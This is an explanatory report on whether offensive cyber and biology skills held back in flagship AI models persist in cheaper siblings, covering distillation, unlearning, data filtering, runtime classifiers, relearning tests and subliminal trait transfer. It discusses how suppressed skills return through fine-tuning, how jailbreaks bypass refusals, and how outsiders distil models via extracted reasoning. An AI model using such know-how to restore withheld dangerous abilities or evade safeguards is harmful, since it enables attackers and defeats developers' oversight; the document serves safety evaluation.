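# Whether offensive cyber and biology skills held back in an AI model family stay out of its cheaper models

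## What it means to hold back a skill in a family of models

A model family is a group of AI models that one developer releases under a common name or generation, at different sizes, prices or levels of access. The most capable member is the flagship, and the rest are its siblings, which are usually cheaper or open to more people. Some language models can now help an attacker, for example by writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or planning how to acquire a pathogen. Developers try to hold back these offensive skills in the models they sell widely. Researchers disagree about how much of a skill is left afterwards and how easily it comes back.

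In April 2026, Anthropic limited its flagship, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners who were securing critical software. It charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. (Tokens are words or pieces of words.) On 16 April it put a sibling model, Claude Opus 4.7, on general sale at a fifth of that price. Anthropic announced that it had experimented with selectively reducing the sibling's cyber abilities during training, and that it had added safeguards to detect and block high-risk requests. It did not explain in the announcement how the reduction worked. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, a report for the trade site ITPro, could not remember another developer deliberately weakening a frontier model. Anthropic still restricts its Mythos line and offers the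 current version only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

### How a sibling learns from a larger model

A developer can train a small model on its own data from the start, or it can use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, and the richest form of distillation copies those probabilities. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of small open models, gives the exact rule. For each context c, training adjusts the student to minimise

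−Σₓ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

where P_T(x | c) is the teacher's probability for token x and P_S(x | c) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the teacher puts 70% on one word and 20% on another, the student learns both numbers, whereas ordinary training on text would show it only the word that the text happened to contain. Developers can also distil more crudely, by having the teacher write answers and training the student on them.

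The same rule applies whether a student starts from random weights or from the weights of a model that already knows a great deal. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever a model has learned. A student that starts from random weights gets all its abilities from its own training. Mistral started from an existing model to make its *Ministral 3* (2026) family. Its engineers removed some of the larger model's layers and narrowed the others (a step called pruning), then trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Meta used the same two steps for its 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). A pruned student may already have some of the larger model's offensive skill before distillation begins.

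Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated the effect of a model's starting weights on how quickly it learns an unwanted skill. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, treating Korean as the skill to remove, and trained a second model of the same design, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started out bilingual learned it quickly, while the one from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic version, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skill, gave the same result. These models had only 100 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial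 flagship. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that two models can give nearly the same answers even though one would learn a missing skill much faster.

A student model that shares its teacher's base weights can inherit the teacher's behavioural traits from training data unrelated to those traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for detecting this. Its test cases are dispositions, such as a preference for a certain animal. We can only guess whether a skill like exploit-writing could transfer the same way.

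### Four kinds of suppression

Suppression is any deliberate step that makes an offensive skill weaker or harder to use. The four main kinds are refusal training, unlearning, withheld training and runtime safeguards. Only withheld training is meant to keep the model from learning the skill.

Refusal training rewards a model for declining dangerous requests. As Lee and colleagues point out, this changes the model's weights so that it is more likely to refuse, but leaves the underlying ability in place. This is why a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, can work. Refusals can also weaken by accident. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model standard safety training and then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) on school mathematics problems. Its average rate of compliance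 with harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, though the problems contained nothing harmful.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it performs badly on chosen material but keeps its other abilities. Much of the evidence on it rests on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions, and the version used in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 3,670. WMDP tests knowledge closely related to weapons work, not the ability to do that work, so a high score does not prove a model dangerous. A model can also raise its score without knowing the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random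 guessing.

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the test has two parts. One pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards the activity produced by a prompt that describes the model as a novice. The other keeps its activity on ordinary text the same. The method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while a general-knowledge score fell by only 1.5 points. The model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

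To test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only hidden it, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answers from the unlearned model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance, which the team took as a sign of real removal. But they also reported that their method does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the model the material again, and Lee and colleagues conclude from several later studies that existing unlearning methods suppress capabilities rather than remove them. The relearning evidence should count for more, because a linear probe can find knowledge only in one easily readable form, while further training can use whatever form is left.

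Withheld training means leaving hazardous data or tasks out of training, so that the model isn't taught the skill directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the post-training alternatives withstood. The filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

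Withholding training may limit cyber skills less than biology skills. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its broader ability with code. A developer can filter out documents about dangerous biological viruses, but it has to train a model on code if it wants to sell one that codes well.

A runtime safeguard is a system around the model, such as a classifier that blocks or reroutes requests. It doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps the whole skill. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group, at the same price. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, and that the company said it would lift some of them for Mythos 5. The main appeal of this kind of suppression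 is that a developer can switch it on or off for each customer.

### What a low score can mean

A sibling model that does badly on a test of offensive skill may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and refuse to use it. A safeguard may also have blocked its answer, or the tester may not have tried hard enough to draw the skill out.

Refusal is the easier problem to deal with if the developer cooperates. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, with the input and output classifiers disabled. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps a tester distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit.

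Poor elicitation is harder to rule out. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, and there is always something more to try. Bathgate reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model reached the end in three of ten attempts. A tester who had stopped after one attempt would probably have recorded a failure. Testers can also run short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

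For suppressed models there is a more direct check, the relearning test. The tester fine-tunes the model on the removed subject and watches how fast the skill returns. The speed means little on its own, since a capable model can learn almost any subject from enough examples, so the tester needs a comparison model that never learned the subject. Lee and colleagues turned the comparison into a scale:

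robustness = (P_method − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the removed subject after relearning, measured for the method under test, for plain unlearning, and for a model trained on filtered data. A result of 0 means the method did no better than plain unlearning, and 1 means the skill came back as slowly as if the model had never had it. The result uses whichever of several learning rates recovered the most performance, which is the right choice when the worry is a determined attacker.

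### Survival as a matter of degree

Whether a skill "survives" suppression is a matter of how much of it returns, how much effort that takes, and what access it requires. A skill that returns in full after an afternoon of fine-tuning is a serious problem in a model whose weights anyone can download, but may hardly matter in one that people can reach only through a chat window. Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some internals, and fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box (everything). These classes roughly match the access customers get.

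| Access | What a user can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (black-box) | Write prompts by hand | All four kinds of suppression, unless a jailbreak works |
| API, a connection for software (black-box) | Send thousands of prompts; build a scaffold, the software and tools that turn a model into an agent | All four, though retrieved documents can supply withheld facts |
| Fine-tuning service (grey-box) | Train the model on chosen data while the developer keeps the weights | Withheld training and runtime safeguards; refusals and unlearning may wear away |
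| Weights (white-box) | Run and alter the model privately | Withheld training, and whatever unlearning outlasts retraining |

An evaluator needs at least as much access to the model as the most likely attacker will have. Showing that the skill is absent, rather than just inaccessible, requires more access, because prompting alone cannot show whether fine-tuning would restore it.

### Suppressed teachers and unsuppressed flagships

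One question about distillation and safety is whether suppressing a skill in a teacher model also suppresses it in a student distilled from that teacher. The evidence is fairly encouraging. When Lee and colleagues unlearned a skill in a teacher and then distilled the teacher into a student with random weights, the student relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher did.

Shang and colleagues found that a student model may not need to start from random weights to lose a skill. Their teacher was one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and their student was Zephyr-7B, which already had the biology knowledge. The student generated text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It then scored 31.3% on a version of the WMDP biology test, and 32.0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. A copy of Zephyr-7B that had undergone ordinary unlearning scored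 28.1% at first but rose to 36.3% after fine-tuning. This result qualifies Lee and colleagues' finding but does not overturn it, because fine-tuning on mathematics problems is a much milder test than deliberate retraining on the removed subject. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the distilled student lost its advantage over a model with ordinary safety training once a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

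The other question is whether a developer can keep a sibling weak when its flagship is not suppressed. Neither set of experiments tests this, since every teacher in them had already gone through some form of suppression. Developers deliberately leave offensive skill in a flagship meant for cyberdefenders. If a sibling learns from such a model, its weakness has to come from the prompts and answers the developer leaves out of the distillation, from its smaller size, or from suppression applied afterwards. The developer could also unlearn the skill in a copy of the flagship and distil the sibling from that copy, which is close to what Lee and colleagues suggest to companies that distil their models anyway.

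A model's smaller size is becoming a weaker reason to expect that it lacks dangerous skills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page, that cheaper model performs as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. If cyber skill follows from general coding ability, a cheaper model that codes nearly as well as the flagship will probably be nearly as capable of cyberattacks, unless the developer has removed some of that capability.

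## Finding out how a sibling was made and what was held back

To judge whether a cheaper model still has an offensive skill, an evaluator needs to find out where the model's weights came from and what kind of suppression the developer applied. The evaluator starts with what the developer has published. The main document is usually a system card (Google calls its version a model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its training, testing and safeguards. Developers disclose much more about suppression than about where the weights came from.

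### One set of weights under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Fable 5, the public version, therefore contains every skill that the restricted Mythos 5 has.

The split stems from Project Glasswing, the restricted programme for Mythos Preview. When the programme began, Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. By June it had decided that Fable 5's safeguards met that standard.

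Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers the requests they flag. The cyber classifier covers exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to weapons. It widened the block to most of biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain that the narrow one was enough, given its concern about well-resourced attackers and the models' growing ability to do real scientific work.

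An evaluator can't tell from the name "Mythos 5" exactly which safeguards are off. Glasswing partners received the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cyber safeguards on. Its announcement calls the biologists' model Mythos 5, but also describes it as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Safeguards can also change while the weights stay the same. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card because it had changed how the safeguard on frontier AI development behaved. A test result for either model means little unless the tester records the date and which safeguards were on.

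Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes two configurations with identical weights, but the public one, Fable 5.1, now lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 did not. Mythos 5.1 also reaches many companies indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security. An evaluator who listed only the models on sale would miss this indirect access.

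The 5.1 card is less clear about what "without safeguards" means. Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users, and in another that it has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities. Anthropic also mentions a separate "helpful-only" version. A model can refuse because of its training even with every classifier off, so an evaluator should ask which of these versions produced each score.

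The newest pair, released in November 2026, follows the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are one underlying model, and organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a detailed review of the new system card, Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the card's training section and those in earlier cards.

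### Skills reduced in training or never taught

Claude Opus 4.7 is different because Anthropic says it tried to weaken the model itself. Anthropic wrote that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities, which leaves open whether the attempt worked and which method it used. It could have left certain tasks out of training, used unlearning to remove a skill the model already had, or rewarded the model for doing badly on attack tasks. Judging by the results of O'Brien and colleagues, leaving tasks out of training would probably hold up best against retraining.

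Anthropic makes a weaker kind of statement about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), it writes, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks," and adds that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. It gives almost the same account of Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model.

This counts as withheld training only in a loose sense. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the data, using methods including deduplication and classification, but it doesn't say whether it removed any security material. It also doesn't say that it left out cyber tasks for safety reasons. A developer might leave them out just because it was building a general-purpose model.

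It is also unclear whether the lack of cyber training separates these models from the flagship. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber strength to its general ability with code. If that is right, leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training held little back, and its gap with Mythos 5 must come mostly from something else, such as size or the amount of training. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them.

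A skill that comes from general ability tends to grow as a developer improves its cheaper models, and this seems to have happened with the Sonnet line. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. By September 2026, the next model, Sonnet 5.5, had cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 5. It was therefore the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those on Anthropic's most capable models, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Higher-risk cyber requests go to Sonnet 5 instead, according to Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). The biology safeguards did not change.

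Claude Opus 5.5, released six days before Sonnet 5.5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, even though Mythos 5.1 cost more and had restricted access. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same cyber policy as Opus 5 and the expanded biology safeguards it had developed for Fable 5. An evaluator who used price or restricted access to identify the model with the strongest cyber skills would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

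Product names are no better as a guide to a model's ancestry. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 an upgrade to Opus 5 and, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the first of a new Claude 5.5 family. Neither description shows whether Anthropic continued training Opus 5's weights, started from scratch or used another model as a teacher.

The company explains its runtime safeguards in much more detail. On Opus 5, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks like harmful cyber use. A second model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. The safeguards let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, because developers do this to make their own software safer. They block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software ships, because that is more often an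 attacker's technique. Verified defenders can apply for exemptions. An evaluator can learn from these details how access to the skill is restricted, but not how much of the skill is in the weights.

### Synthetic data and the question of distillation

The training section of the Opus 5 card doesn't show whether Opus 5 was distilled from Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", but does not name those models or say how much of the data they generated. The synthetic data could be web pages that a small model cleaned up, or it could include solutions to difficult problems that Mythos 5 wrote and Opus 5 was trained to imitate, which would be the cruder form of distillation.

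The same phrase appears in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the most capable model it had ever trained, so no stronger Anthropic model could have taught it. The phrase also appears for Opus 4.7 in a third-party copy of the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic summarises its models. It therefore seems to be standard wording, and is very weak evidence that any particular model had a stronger teacher.

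We also can't tell from the timing whether Mythos 5 was used to train Opus 5. Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Mythos 5 and did nearly as well on several tests. We would expect that if Mythos 5 had been used, but also if one company had trained both models on similar data with similar methods.

Anthropic has published more about how it stops outsiders from distilling Claude. Fable 5's classifiers screen for such attempts, and Constantin reports that Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet with classifiers that stop users from extracting its reasoning. The concern is realistic, because in August 2026, according to Constantin, researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of model reasoning from public records of agents running on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems. Anyone who trains a model on material like this could pass on some of the original's abilities without its runtime safeguards, and the original's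 developer might never know the new model existed.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives one description of training for all three. OpenAI used public data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It then trained the models to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This description does not explain how Terra and Luna relate to Sol. They could be distilled from Sol, pruned from it or trained separately.

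OpenAI also says it used safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. It gives sexual content involving minors as an example but does not say whether the classifiers also removed material on cyberattacks or pathogens, so an evaluator can't conclude from this that OpenAI withheld training in either skill.

The suppression OpenAI describes consists of safety training and runtime safeguards, which it adapted to each model. The safeguards include systems that scan certain conversations and look for suspicious patterns across many of them. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI does not list Luna as having these classifiers, although it treats all three models as highly capable in both cyber and biology. Evidence that Sol's safeguards work is therefore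 not evidence that Luna's do.

Google DeepMind states in its model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), that the model "is based on Gemini 3 Flash", and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. This is more than Anthropic or OpenAI discloses for most siblings, but "based on" could mean that Google continued training the older model's weights, or that it reused the design and data for a new model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% on a test of coding in a terminal, compared with 58.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 70.3% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The card does not explain where the improvement came from, or whether Google used a larger model as a teacher.

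Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for the risks and mitigations. An evaluator therefore has to check one model's card for the training data and another's for the safeguards, then work out whether both descriptions still apply to the model on sale.

Developers can explain precisely how they made a smaller model. Google published the exact distillation rule for its Gemma 2 models, and Mistral described how it pruned and distilled Ministral 3. Outsiders can already inspect the weights of both families, so the developers give away less by explaining how they made them. With closed commercial models, the developer's explanation may be the only evidence outsiders get of how a model was made.

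| Model | Origin as disclosed | Suppression as disclosed | What the disclosure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same weights as the Mythos model with the same number | Runtime safeguards on cyber and biology | Which models wrote the synthetic training data |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Same weights as Fable | Some runtime safeguards relaxed, depending on the customer | The same, and sometimes which safeguards are still on |
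| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mixed data, including synthetic data | An attempt to reduce cyber skill in training; runtime safeguards | The method, and how well it worked |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A general model without targeted cyber training | Runtime safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Whether the lack of cyber training was a safety measure |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed data, including synthetic data; no deliberate cyber training | Runtime safeguards | Whether Mythos wrote any of the data; whether filters removed security material |
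| Claude Opus 5.5 | "Upgrade" to Opus 5 | Cyber policy from Opus 5; biology safeguards from Fable | What "upgrade" means for the weights |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "Upgrade" over Sonnet 5 | New cyber safeguards; same biology safeguards as Sonnet 5 | What "upgrade" means for the weights |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | One shared account of training | Safety training; runtime safeguards that differ by model | How Terra and Luna relate to Sol |
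| Gemini 3.5 Flash | "Based on" Gemini 3 Flash | Mitigations as described for Gemini 3.1 Pro | What "based on" means; whether it had a larger teacher |

### Working with an unknown origin

An evaluator can measure what a model can do today without knowing its origin. Testing Opus 5 with its safeguards off and with enough effort gives an estimate of its cyber skill, whether or not Mythos taught it. The origin matters more for predicting what the model could do after someone changed it. An evaluator who saw only the answers of Lee and colleagues' two student models could not have told which one would relearn the missing skill faster.

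If Opus 4.7 does badly on a test of exploit-writing, even in a helpful-only version, an evaluator would need a relearning test and a suitable comparison model to find out whether it ever learned the skill. Outsiders are unlikely to have these for a commercial model. Anthropic could settle much of the question by naming the method it used.

A developer may have used distillation without disclosing it, and a sibling can perform almost as well as its flagship without having been distilled from it. Even if the flagship is confirmed as the teacher, the offensive skill may or may not have transferred, since that depends partly on what the developer had the teacher write.

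The most useful questions for a developer are which weights training started from, which models wrote the synthetic data, whether any of that data concerned security or biology, at what stage the developer suppressed the skill, and whether it kept a copy of the model from before then. The developer could answer an evaluator confidentially without publishing its whole training method.

Until it gets answers, an evaluator should make cautious assumptions. If the developer describes only refusal training and runtime safeguards, the evaluator should assume that the weights contain whatever skill the model would show without those measures. If the developer claims to have reduced a skill but doesn't name the method, the evaluator should treat the skill as hidden rather than absent until a relearning test suggests otherwise.

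## What distillation passes on and what it leaves behind

Even if a developer confirms that it distilled a cheaper model from its flagship, an evaluator has to work out which of the flagship's abilities the cheaper model acquired. The student learns whatever the teacher's outputs show. It may also acquire things the outputs don't show, depending largely on the weights it had when distillation began. Two groups of experiments on this question seem at first to contradict each other. In one, the student doesn't acquire a skill that the teacher has learned to hide, while in the other, a student picks up its teacher's preferences from lists of numbers.

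### Matching a model that never had the skill

In Lee and colleagues' English and Korean experiment, both students matched the oracle, but the one that had started out bilingual recovered its Korean far faster when retrained. The bilingual model had trained on a billion tokens of each language, and the oracle on a billion tokens of English alone. Both students had a KL divergence from the oracle close to zero, which is the value when two sets of probabilities agree. The retraining was a strong attack, with about 8 million tokens of Korean and ten learning rates (the size of each training step). The arithmetic models had about 300 million parameters, three times as many as the language models.

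The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on outputs changes the weights only as much as needed to change the outputs. Cutting the link between a Korean prompt and the parts of the network that handle Korean takes a much smaller change than dismantling those parts. Once the answers look right, training doesn't push the weights any further, so the parts remain and later training on Korean only has to restore the link.

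An oracle's answers are also the best target this kind of training could have. Practical unlearning methods only approximate those answers, so they are unlikely to remove more.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers don't have an oracle to copy, and to make one they would have to find and remove every relevant document in the training data, then train a second model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tested whether an ordinary unlearned model could take the oracle's place. They unlearned the skill in one model, then trained a randomly initialised model of the same design to match the first model's outputs, a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

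Each of the three unlearning methods tested minimises the sum of two losses. One damages performance on the unwanted material (the forget set), and the other protects performance on the wanted material (the retain set).

| Method | What training minimises | Effect on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | −L_forget + L_retain | The model predicts the text badly |
| Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) | L_uniform + L_retain | The model gives every possible next token about the same probability |
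| Representation misdirection (RMU) | L_misdirect + L_preserve | Internal activity in chosen layers moves towards a random direction |

L_forget and L_retain are the model's ordinary errors in predicting text from the forget and retain sets, so the minus sign in GradDiff means that training increases errors on the forget set. L_uniform is the distance between the model's predictions and an even spread over all tokens. L_misdirect is the distance between the model's internal activity and the random direction, and L_preserve keeps the activity on the retain set close to what it was. RMU comes from Li and colleagues' work on the WMDP test.

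These methods take little compute. Ten training steps of MaxEnt cut the arithmetic model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The distillation afterwards took far more compute, since each student trained for as many steps as the original model had.

The student models in the language experiment were trained on the same mixture of text as the original model, including a great deal of Korean. They didn't learn Korean because they were trained to match the teacher's prediction at each token rather than the actual next token, and unlearning had made the teacher's predictions for Korean text useless.

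With all three methods, the students relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation helps less when unlearning strikes a poor balance between removing the unwanted skill and keeping the wanted one. A student can still learn some multiplication from a teacher that gets some of it right.

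### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper option and developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It starts with an unlearned model, damages a copy of it, and then repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged version. The damage follows this formula:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

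Here θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to shrink the old weights, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1 the copy is a new network. In their main comparison the researchers used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds noise at 6% of its usual strength. They then distilled until the copy regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had gone through the whole pretraining dataset once.

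More damage made the skill harder to relearn, but the repair also took longer. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Partial robustness also took substantial compute, with about half the robustness requiring about 30% of the compute of full retraining. The noise itself mattered little, and shrinking the weights alone could also work.

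Lee and colleagues then tested UNDO on hazardous knowledge instead of artificial skills. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and measured the model's biology and cyber scores on WMDP. They shrank the weights by a quarter, added no noise, and tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the repaired model in seven different ways. The knowledge came back more slowly than it did after unlearning alone, in both subjects and with both unlearning methods, MaxEnt and RMU.

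UNDO also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other unlearning methods designed to resist retraining achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic. Stronger damage lowered MMLU scores much further. The original model scored 55%. After distillation it scored 49% with α at 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is what random guessing would get on a four-choice test.

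Lee and colleagues blame too little retraining. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to train Gemma-2-2B. With α at 0.6, their small language models needed about 35% of their pretraining data to recover. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be about 700 billion tokens, which a large developer could afford. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. On real hazardous knowledge, the published evidence supports only a modest benefit.

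### Whether this is data filtering by another route

Unlearn-and-Distill may work much like data filtering. RMU roughly teaches a model to produce noise when text looks hazardous and otherwise behave as before. A student that copies this model gets a useful training signal from ordinary text and noise from hazardous text. A developer could get much the same result by training a small classifier on the same few labelled examples and skipping the text it flags. If so, the method needs fewer labels because a model does the labelling, and distillation adds little.

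Data filtering and unlearning can still give different results, because a student learns from all the probabilities its teacher assigns. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has offices in Leeds and Turin, and a developer filters out every document that mentions Turin. When the remaining text reads "the company has an office in", the teacher still gives Turin a high probability, and the student learns about both offices. Unlearning changes the teacher's predictions, so it could prevent this if it works well enough. A developer can also keep unlearning until the teacher's answers look safe, but can see the effect of a data filter only after training a new model. Lee and colleagues compared their method only with perfect filtering, so their results don't show how it compares with filtering by a cheap classifier.

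The oracle experiment also suggests a more pessimistic conclusion about unlearning in general. A network spreads an ability such as multiplication across weights that also support other abilities, so removing it for good may require rebuilding much of the network, with a matching amount of compute. If so, there may be no unlearning method that is robust and also needs little compute. Experiments on two artificial skills in small models can't establish this, but the UNDO results are consistent with it, since robustness rose with the amount of rebuilding.

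If rebuilding is necessary, distillation is a good time to do it, because the developer is already paying to train new weights. A developer that prunes its flagship to make a sibling benefits less. Pruning, like UNDO, damages a network before distillation repairs it, but UNDO weakens every weight, while pruning deletes some and keeps the rest at full strength. The remaining weights may include those that support the unwanted skill.

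### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect, which they named subliminal learning, that seems to point the other way. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions. When the instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

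In the original work, the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As Egan and colleagues put it, one small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simple case shows why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J describe how the model's outputs change as its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηJᵀJδ. The part of that change that points in the teacher's direction is

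δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative, because it is a square. The input can be a list of numbers or a cake recipe. But the result holds only because the same J appears twice, once for the teacher and once for the student, and this is true only if they start from the same weights. For a student with other starting weights, the step could point in any direction.

This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues' findings. Their bilingual student already had Korean in its starting weights, and the oracle it learned from had none. In subliminal learning, the trait comes from the teacher, and it passes so easily because teacher and student share starting weights. A student that starts from random weights has no hidden skill to begin with and isn't especially prone to picking up its teacher's hidden traits.

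Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a number called the rank. The preference passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. If they are right, the effect poses little risk for a developer that trains all of a sibling's weights.

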